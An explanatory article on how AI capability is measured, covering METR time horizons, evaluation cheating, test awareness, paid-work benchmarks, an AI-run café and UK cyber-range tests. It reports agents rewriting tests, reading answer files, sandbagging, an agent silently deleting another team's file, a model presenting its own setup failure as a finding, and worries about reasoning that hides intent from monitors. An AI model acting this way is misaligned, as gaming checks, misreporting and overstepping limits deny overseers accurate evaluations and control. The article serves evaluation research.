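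METR is also trying a measure that doesn't require timing anyone on week-long tasks. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which METR randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compares two models on a single task, so it doesn't show how much either would help a researcher who had no AI before.

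### Tidy tasks and messy jobs

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that marks the result. Most jobs involve deciding what to do, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. Rein agreed that this was a real limitation. He said one of his colleagues would not call any of METR's tasks messy, because a program can mark them all.

METR's data support the objection. In the original study, agents did worse on messier tasks than human completion time alone would predict. In later work, METR found that agents scored substantially lower when it judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Rein had also been checking dozens of attempts at SWE-bench tasks by hand to see whether solutions that passed the tests had broken something else.

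He gave three reasons for concentrating on software. The dangers that METR worries about depend on AI's ability in programming, cybersecurity and AI research. Programs can grade this work cheaply. AI companies also focus on software, and they could apply their training methods to other work fairly easily if those methods are general. He called the last reason the weakest.

METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, and Rein recalled that the horizons on question-answering tests were close to those for software. But he remembered a horizon of only a couple of minutes on tasks that involve clicking through ordinary computer programs. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

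Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap using figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside their companies. He finds that the expected METR horizons at 80% reliability are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at METR's latest rate.

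Naam used horizons converted from scores on Epoch AI's index rather than ones METR had measured, so some of the gap could come from the conversion. The companies' tasks also differ from METR's in more ways than messiness. But the 33-fold gap is much larger than the errors ErnestScribbler found in METR's human times, and it is in the direction you would expect from METR's own research.

### Whose hour?

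The people METR timed were professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They had never seen the tasks before, so METR says they probably took longer than someone who does similar work every day. It compares them to new hires or freelancers, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

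The treatment of failed attempts has the opposite effect. METR calculates human times from successful attempts only, so a task that most people failed looks as easy as one that everyone finished in the same time. ErnestScribbler found that including failures would raise horizons by 28 to 47%, because the same tasks would count as longer.

Rein agreed that a failure is some evidence of difficulty, but he said it is hard to interpret. The person may never have used an important tool, or may have got bored. METR pays bonuses for success, which can lead people to give up early and move on to a task they are more likely to finish. A success is much clearer evidence, since it shows that someone could do the task in that time.

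Filan's deeper objection was that METR times only people with the right training, which leaves out the years it took them to get it. Multiplying two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation if you know how, but few people would call them equally difficult.

Rein replied that this was deliberate. Many benchmarks already test whether AI can answer questions that require rare expertise, and models do very well on them. METR wanted to measure something closer to the ability to carry out a long series of actions. He had considered counting the actions directly but found them hard to define. The horizon is therefore a poor guide to how much a model knows.

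### What cheating does to a score

An agent asked to make some tests pass might rewrite the tests instead. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent satisfies the scoring rule without doing the job. NIST uses the term solution contamination for a related form of cheating, in which the agent finds information it would not have in the real situation, for example by looking up the published fix for a bug.

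Gray Swan, an AI security company, began publishing its own tests of this behaviour in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The 62.8% in the table comes from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
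| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. With only 25 scenarios, the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% means very little, but the one between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to come from the choice of scenarios.

Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected, even if this would not fool an automatic marker. In one scenario, the user asked for more free space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report the deletion. Because the definition includes cases like this, subtracting a model's cheating rate in Gray Swan's table from its score on another benchmark would not correct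 that score.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, shows more clearly how cheating affects scores. It tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and audited every run. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some had searched the internet for published solutions, and others had read the answer from the testing system's files.

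The models' ability to complete tasks without cheating probably lies between those two figures. Counting a cheated pass as a success overstates that ability, while counting it as a failure may understate it, since the model might have solved the task properly if no shortcut had been available.

A strict warning against cheating, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, reduced the models' rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning than without one.

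Undetected cheating can inflate a time horizon. Suppose the agent in the earlier worked example, which has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 without cheating, cheats its way to a pass in one out of five runs that it would otherwise have failed. If p is its pass rate without cheating, its measured pass rate is 0.2 + 0.8p, which equals 50% when p is 37.5%. On the original curve, p falls to 37.5% at 108 minutes, so cheating nearly doubles the measured horizon.

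METR tries to prevent this by searching its records for cheating with language models and keywords. Several people then check the suspicious runs and change the scores where necessary. How much a search finds depends on how thorough it is and what the agents had access to. According to Kouremetis, NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its records from one hacking benchmark. In Dreadnode's study, cheated passes made up about 15% of all runs:

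0.415 × 0.371 ≈ 0.15

The 0.371 is the share of passes that involved cheating. The two studies used different models and conditions, so the gap doesn't prove that NIST missed most of the cheating. NIST says its tool may have missed some cases. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* advises testers to look for cheating proactively.

How often an agent cheats also depends on its surroundings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw that a teammate had cheated and got away with it, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The same model may therefore cheat far more often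 in a team than it does when tested alone.

### When a model knows it is being tested

Tests often look artificial, and models sometimes recognise them. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains more than 10,000 agent runs for studying this and other behaviour. In 103 runs, agents tried to get around a task's rules without being prompted to. In 32, they gave up with plenty of budget left, and 34 showed other unusual behaviour, such as reasoning about being in a test. These counts don't show how common the behaviour is, partly because METR produced another 1,505 runs by prompting or editing agents to behave in ways such as sabotaging their own work.

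A model that recognises a test can score lower or higher than it otherwise would. In a test of ability, a model could fail on purpose to seem weak, which researchers call sandbagging. If the agent in the worked example deliberately failed one in five of the tasks it could do, its pass rate would fall from p to 0.8p, and its measured horizon would fall from 60 to about 33 minutes. In a test of behaviour, such as Gray Swan's, a model might be more honest than usual because it suspects that someone is watching. Gray Swan keeps its questions private, but a model can still notice that a situation looks staged.

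A model may also recognise a test and behave as it would have anyway, so a remark about being tested is only a reason to look more closely. METR did so with GPT-5 by having an AI system review the reasoning GPT-5 wrote while it worked. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and uncovered many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions also made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

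This method works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Rein worried that a future model could write reasoning that looks harmless while working towards something else, and that it might understand METR's tests well enough to game them. By the time of the interview, METR had already begun putting more work into measuring how well people can monitor a model.

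## Tests based on paid work

Researchers wrote METR's tasks to test AI, and a program can mark nearly all of them. Other tests use work that people are paid to do, such as writing a sales report or drawing a floor plan, and have people judge the results. These tests are much closer to a real job than the bar exam is to a lawyer's daily work, but they are slower, more expensive and harder to repeat.

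Three studies from 2025 tested AI on paid work and got very different results. OpenAI's GDPval found that the best models nearly matched professionals. The Remote Labor Index found that the best agent failed more than 97% of freelance projects. A trial by METR found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

### GDPval: which piece of work is better?

OpenAI chose the occupations in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) by their weight in the American economy. It started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it took the occupations with the largest total pay among those that consist mostly of computer work, meaning that GPT-4o classed at least 60% of their tasks as digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

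Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 of the tasks. These take a professional a median of five hours each.

Experts in the same occupation scored each model on those 220 tasks by comparing its work with the professional's, with both unlabeled. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the first results, did at least as well as the professional 47.6% of the time, compared with 39.0% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for GPT-4o. Claude did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly.

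Experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task for each model. The comparisons were also not perfectly blind, because models have recognisable styles and Grok's name occasionally appeared in its responses.

These scores come from the 220 tasks that OpenAI released. Developers could now train on those tasks, so a rise in later scores needs the same caution as a rise on SWE-bench Verified. The 1,100 unreleased tasks could serve as a check on any such rise.

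Part of the gap between GPT-5 and the professionals came from avoidable errors. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. OpenAI added instructions to turn documents into images and inspect them before finishing. The longer prompt eliminated the squares and raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points.

GDPval leaves out much of what makes office work difficult. Each request contains everything the model needs, and the model answers once. It can't ask a colleague what the client wants, and it doesn't need to know the firm's own software or unwritten habits. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of giving less context by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter versions did not explain where to find the data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

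### From a win rate to time saved

GPT-5 finished GDPval tasks 90 times as fast as the professionals, at 1/474 of the cost. These ratios assume that nobody checks the work. Patwardhan and colleagues also considered a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task again if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

M is the model's time, R is the time to review its work, w is its win rate, and H is the professional's time without AI. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, so

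T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The professional saves 44 minutes, or 11%. With GPT-4o, the same formula gives about 464 minutes, so trying the model first would have added about an hour.

The formula also shows how good a model has to be before it saves any time. T equals H when

w = (M + R) / H = 113.5 / 404 ≈ 28%

A model can therefore lose to the professional about seven times in ten and still break even, as long as checking its work is much quicker than doing the task.

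The calculation probably underrates the model in one respect, because a losing answer may still be usable. OpenAI had other experts review the tasks GPT-5 had lost, and they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29% of the losing answers as bad or worse, including about 3% as catastrophic, a category for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer.

The formula leaves out the cost of such errors. Suppose GPT-5 makes a catastrophic error in 1.8% of all tasks (3% of the 61% it loses), the reviewer misses one in ten of these errors, and each missed error costs $20,000. The expected loss is then about $37 per task. By OpenAI's figures, using GPT-5 saves about $55 per task, so these rare errors would cancel about two-thirds of that saving.

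### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the *Remote Labor Index* from work that freelancers had already done (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 358 people through the freelance website Upwork and bought 550 of their past projects at an average price of $41 each. After filtering these and adding some work from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours, and a few had taken more than 100. Ten of the projects are public, and the rest are private.

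An agent receives the client's brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects where the majority votes yes.

| Agent (October 2025) | Projects passed, out of 240 | Automation rate | Value of passed projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 |
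| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 |

All 240 projects together were worth $143,991, so Manus would have earned about 1.2% of the money.

Only four projects separate the first agent from the last, so the ranking is very uncertain. A test that is too hard, like a saturated one, can't rank agents reliably. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had graders compare two agents' attempts at the same project and say which came closer to success. On this measure, newer models generally beat older ones, although almost all attempts still failed.

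The failures were often obvious. About 46% of the agents' submissions were poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% included corrupted files. Some had more than one of these faults. An agent might deliver an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, or draw a house that changed from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

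The graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, which sounds far better than the 71% for GDPval. But agreement is easy when nearly everything fails. Two graders who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time:

0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.95

The high agreement is therefore weak evidence that graders could judge borderline cases reliably. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as models improve and more cases become borderline.

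### Why GPT-5 scored 39% on one test and 1.7% on the other

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compared GPT-5's work with a professional's and set a similar standard for success. Most of the difference in GPT-5's results probably comes from the kind of work. GDPval has many documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while the Remote Labor Index has much more design, video and 3D modelling. Mazeika and colleagues observed that agents often couldn't check their own work in fields such as architecture and game development, where checking requires viewing the result from several angles or playing it.

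The median project in the Remote Labor Index also takes more than twice as long as the median published GDPval task. In GDPval, GPT-5 and the other models won most often on tasks of less than two hours and less often as tasks grew longer.

Differences in grading could have affected the results, but the direction is unclear. Graders for the Remote Labor Index knew which work was the freelancer's, which could have biased them against the agent. They also spent an average of 11 minutes on each comparison, while GDPval's experts took 109 minutes the first time they graded a task. A grader working quickly would notice a missing video but might miss a subtle mistake in a spreadsheet, which would favour the agent.

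GDPval covers salaried office work that fits into a written request. The Remote Labor Index covers freelance projects and excludes tutoring, project management and other work that involves dealing with people, so neither score is the share of jobs that AI can do. An accounting firm would learn more from GDPval, and an animation studio would learn more from the Remote Labor Index.

Researchers also disagree about which work a test should cover. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue against choosing fields by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few of them. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and finance. This is a sensible way to track the most advanced models, but it is less helpful to an estate agent because GDPx deliberately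 leaves out real estate. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, so the total score on GDPx, like the Epoch Capabilities Index, can hide a weakness in one field.

### Did AI make experienced programmers faster?

GDPval uses a formula to estimate the time AI saves. METR measured it directly in a randomised trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They did 246 tasks on those projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

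The table shows what the results would mean for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Effect of AI on time | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before the study | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 119 minutes |

The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, and much better ones had replaced them by late 2026. The programmers also knew their projects extremely well, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the study that might explain the slowdown, including the projects' size and quality standards. A benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified checks whether a fix passes some tests, but a maintainer may also care whether the code is tidy and well documented.

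The gap between what the programmers believed and what was measured is probably the more lasting finding. They had just done the work and still got the direction of the effect wrong. A company that asks its staff whether AI saves them time could easily get a similarly mistaken answer. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are also vulnerable to such errors, because both rely on professionals' own reports of how long their work took.

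These trials get harder to run as AI improves, because they need people who will work without it. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take an hour, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves two hours out of ten, or 20%. But the programmer may keep those four tasks out of the study to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. The trial would then measure no benefit. The programmers who rely on AI most may also refuse to take part.

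A trial that compares two AI models, like METR's later pilot, avoids this problem because every participant gets some AI help, but it can't measure the benefit of using AI over working without it.

### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

By autumn 2026, models had improved greatly on almost every benchmark, so the 2025 scores are a poor guide to what AI could do by then. Epoch AI's tests on its own work are more recent. In an earlier essay, Epoch AI had proposed that people test AI on tasks they do regularly and repeat the tests as models improve. Its researcher Anson Ho tried this on his own job, and the AI agents failed every task.

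In October, Epoch AI reported on a larger version that tested six models on 11 tasks. The tasks included designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools and planning experiments. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. Each had one attempt and no human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI graded the work of AI models against lists of requirements that it would apply to its own staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65% of the requirements. The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models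 it was testing.

A score of 65% does not mean that the models could replace 65% of the staff. A piece of work usually has to meet every important requirement before an employer will use it. Take an invented task with ten requirements, and suppose that a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others. It would meet all ten only about 1% of the time:

0.65¹⁰ ≈ 0.013

If a model met each of a task's ten requirements 95% of the time, it would meet all ten in about 60% of attempts. This calculation assumes that the requirements are independent, which real ones are not, but it shows how a model could meet most requirements and still produce very little finished work. It also suggests that usefulness could rise suddenly once individual errors become rare.

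New models still fell short in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. A model can therefore lead a ranking that combines dozens of benchmarks and still fall short of what one small research organisation expects from its staff.

Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the test difficult, but it makes the average understate how much of Epoch AI's work AI can do. The test has only 11 tasks, all from one employer, so the result may not apply to other offices.

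Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's economic impact. Benchmark makers often set the difficulty by what earlier AI systems could do rather than what a job requires. Benchmark makers also prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train their models for the test. Epoch AI found in its polling that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task, which fits the finding that models do well on some requirements and fail others.

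### A café with an AI manager

The most realistic test is to have an AI system run a real business. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 and put an agent nicknamed Mona in charge. *The barista is human*, an Associated Press story (Brooks, 2026), reports that human baristas make and serve the coffee. The agent, which runs on Google's Gemini, hires staff, manages stock and oversees almost everything else.

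About a month after opening, the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left from a budget of more than $21,000. Much of the money had been spent on one-time set-up costs, according to The Durango Herald's version of the story, so these figures don't show whether the café will eventually make a profit.

The agent's mistakes are more informative. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the agent ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Few people would think to put either problem in a written test, because a human manager would avoid both by looking around the kitchen.

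There was no café run by a human manager with the same budget, street and opening date to compare this one with, and many new cafés lose money at first. The baristas also corrected some of the agent's errors, so the accounts reflect their judgement as well as the agent's. The novelty of an AI manager may also have attracted customers.

Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs is more optimistic. He told Fortune (2026) that AI agents now run real businesses without a human decision-maker and have passed government labour inspections. He advises large companies to build an AI-run shadow copy of themselves to find out how close they are to being replaceable. Andon Labs builds its reputation on such experiments, so it benefits if companies take them seriously. But a shadow copy would have an advantage over the café, because the company could compare the AI's decisions with those its managers made at the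 same time.

### What realism costs

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index take far longer to grade than an exam with an answer key. For GDPval, OpenAI needed 1,980 comparisons per model at more than an hour each, which is about a year of full-time work. The Remote Labor Index needs 720 shorter judgements, which take about 137 hours in total. OpenAI trained an automatic grader for GDPval that agrees with experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which experts agree with each other, but it still recommends human graders.

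| Test | Realism | Cost and speed | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Real kinds of work, with unusually complete instructions | About 2,000 hours of expert grading per model | Good, but the 220 tasks are now public |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects from real freelancers, but no contact with the client | About 137 hours of grading per agent | Good, though outsiders can't see most of the projects |
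| METR's trial | Programmers' own work on their own projects | Months of skilled people's time | Poor, because tools and people's habits change |
| Epoch AI's tasks | One employer's current work | Slow to grade, but only 11 tasks | Fair, if the tasks and standards stay the same |
| Andon Café | A real business with real customers | More than $21,000, and at least months to judge profit | Very poor |

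The most realistic tests are the hardest to repeat, because real work depends on particular people, places and times. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are therefore better for tracking progress from year to year, while the café is better for discovering kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for.

### When a firm should run its own test

A published score is often enough for a choice that is easy to reverse. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Someone who wants help with online forms can reasonably try the newer model first and switch back if it works less well.

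Firms should test a model on their own work before letting it do a job unsupervised, reorganising a team around it, or using it where a mistake could be expensive. They should also test it if the work depends on private data, house style or unwritten knowledge, because published benchmarks mostly leave these out. Epoch AI's experience suggests that even a very high general ranking does not replace this testing.

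The firm can start with tasks its staff recently finished. It should give the model the same instructions the employee received, including the vague ones, and ask the people who normally approve the work to judge the employee's version and the model's without knowing which is which. It should also time the checking and correction rather than rely on estimates, because the programmers in METR's study badly misjudged their own speed.

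The break-even formula from GDPval shows whether the model is worth using. If a task takes an employee two hours and checking the model's version takes 30 minutes, the model has to succeed at least 25% of the time to break even, ignoring its running time. If checking takes 90 minutes, it has to succeed at least 75% of the time. So a firm may save more by choosing work that is quick to check than by choosing a slightly better model.

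A small trial can settle whether a model is useful, but not whether it is safe to leave alone. Suppose that a model completes 20 tasks out of 20. If its true failure rate were 14%, it would still have about a 5% chance of such a perfect run:

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

The firm would need about 300 successes in a row to be equally confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Until then, it should have someone check any work where a single failure would be costly.

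## A test built for one danger: the UK's simulated company networks

A government that wants to know whether a model could break into a defended organisation unaided can't safely test it on a real one. Familiar exams and coding benchmarks don't measure this ability either, because a model that can repair software may still be unable to attack a company. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has AI agents attack them.

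### From puzzles to networks

AISI began by questioning models in a chat, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver exploits a weakness in a small computer system to find hidden text. AISI stopped adapting public puzzles of this kind because they were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring that real attackers face (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*).

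Most puzzles also test one skill at a time, but a real attack has dozens of steps. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, observes in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well on single tasks but fail to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors.

A range is a network of simulated computers and services. In its early ranges, AISI arranged weaknesses into a chain that led from the starting point to the goal. The agent gets an objective and works without human help. AISI records how many steps the agent completes and whether it reaches the end. The first range, "The Last Ones", simulates a small, weakly defended company. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment.

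AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections and follows many standard defensive practices. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. To succeed, an agent must gain administrator control of the research section and prove it by obtaining a particular secret.

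According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI planted no route through this network. Real companies don't leave weaknesses on purpose either, so a success here is more informative than one on the earlier ranges, where a model could win by finding a weakness the designers had left for it.

### From April to December

The table gives the number of runs in which a model completed the whole attack. The April figure comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and the May figures from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

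| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
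| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

No model had finished The Last Ones before April. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved Zero Energy, a much harder range, in every completed run. An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

The attacks were also cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took the five hours in the title and cost about $50. AISI spent five months building the range, but as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, that build time doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

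### How the test differed from a real attack

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. The result therefore shows what the models can do without safeguards, which a developer needs to know when deciding how strong the safeguards should be. A criminal using the public version would still face them, so the result doesn't show what a criminal could do. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into forbidden cyber work, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also has filters in addition to these refusals.

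Zero Energy also had no active defenders. It ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system watched for intruders and responded. In a real company, a 15-hour attack would give a security team time to react. The models may be worse at staying hidden than at attacking networks. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September evaluation, the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, calls for tests with active defenders.

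The third difference came from a mistake in setting up the network, which gave the models access to internal systems that should have been out of reach at the start. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the test.

For a rough idea of how these conditions matter, divide an attack into three parts:

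chance of success = F × G × U

F is the chance of gaining a foothold, G is the chance of reaching the goal from there if nobody intervenes, and U is the chance that defenders don't stop the attack. Zero Energy mostly measured G. Twelve successes in a row suggest that G was high on this network, though a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time. All 12 runs used the same network, so they don't measure how much G varies between companies.

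Suppose that F is 30%, G is 100% and U is 50%. An attack on one company then succeeds 15% of the time, far less often than on Zero Energy. But an attacker who tried 20 such companies would probably break into at least one:

1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 96%

These values are invented, and the attacker would need a model without working safeguards. But a model that fails against most companies could still be a serious danger to companies as a group.

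*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some smaller differences. AISI had turned off a built-in Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation, and the computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Both probably made the attack easier. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

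Other conditions held the models back. They had no internet access, and a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance might have improved their results. AISI therefore describes the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". This applies only to the simulation, and the models might succeed less often against a real company.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI has its own rules for dangerous capabilities, called the Preparedness Framework. "Critical" is the top level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

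- The model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help.
- The model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had, making it the first model to do so.

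Part of OpenAI's evidence was GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which models build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried about contamination, so it made an internal version with 20 newer flaws, on which Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

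Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It also at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

AISI's December result came too late to affect that first decision, but it supports the rating, mainly by providing evidence for the second condition. The agents received only an objective and did original research to reach it, including running experiments and building their own tools. The setup error weakens the claim that they carried out the attack from start to finish. The result is less relevant to the first condition, which concerns many real systems.

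It is also debatable how hardened Zero Energy was. In September, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's result, because the two organisations used different targets and one of Zero Energy's protections was off. But "hardened" has no agreed measure, so two careful testers could disagree about whether a model has crossed OpenAI's threshold.

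Other organisations also have decisions to make. The NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

### Why a threshold needs a different test

Unlike a ranking test, which has to separate models at many levels of ability, a threshold test only has to separate models just below a line from those just above it. Under the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, if a test has a slope of 4 and its difficulty is at the danger line, a model half a unit below the line succeeds 12% of the time and a model half a unit above it succeeds 88% of the time. But models 1.5 and 2 units above the line both succeed more than 99% of the time, so the test can't rank them.

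Zero Energy is similar. Both Astra models had perfect success rates, so the test was already saturated as a ranking of the leading models when it was first used. Those perfect results are the useful finding for the threshold question.

The two kinds of test also need different token limits. AISI tracks progress with a time horizon for hacking tasks, similar to METR's but based on 80% success. In February it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. To keep the results comparable over time, AISI allows each model only 2.5 million tokens per task, which it acknowledges understates what models can do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. A limit of 2.5 million would have ended a typical run about 3% of the way through, and a tester might have concluded that the model was harmless.

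That would be a costly mistake. Let p be the probability that a model is over the line, c the cost of strong safeguards, and L the harm that they would prevent if it is. The safeguards are worth having when

p × L > c, or p > c / L

If the harm would be 20 times the cost of preparing for it, a 5% chance of that harm is enough to justify preparing. So OpenAI could reasonably begin to prepare when it knew only that it could not rule out the Critical level.

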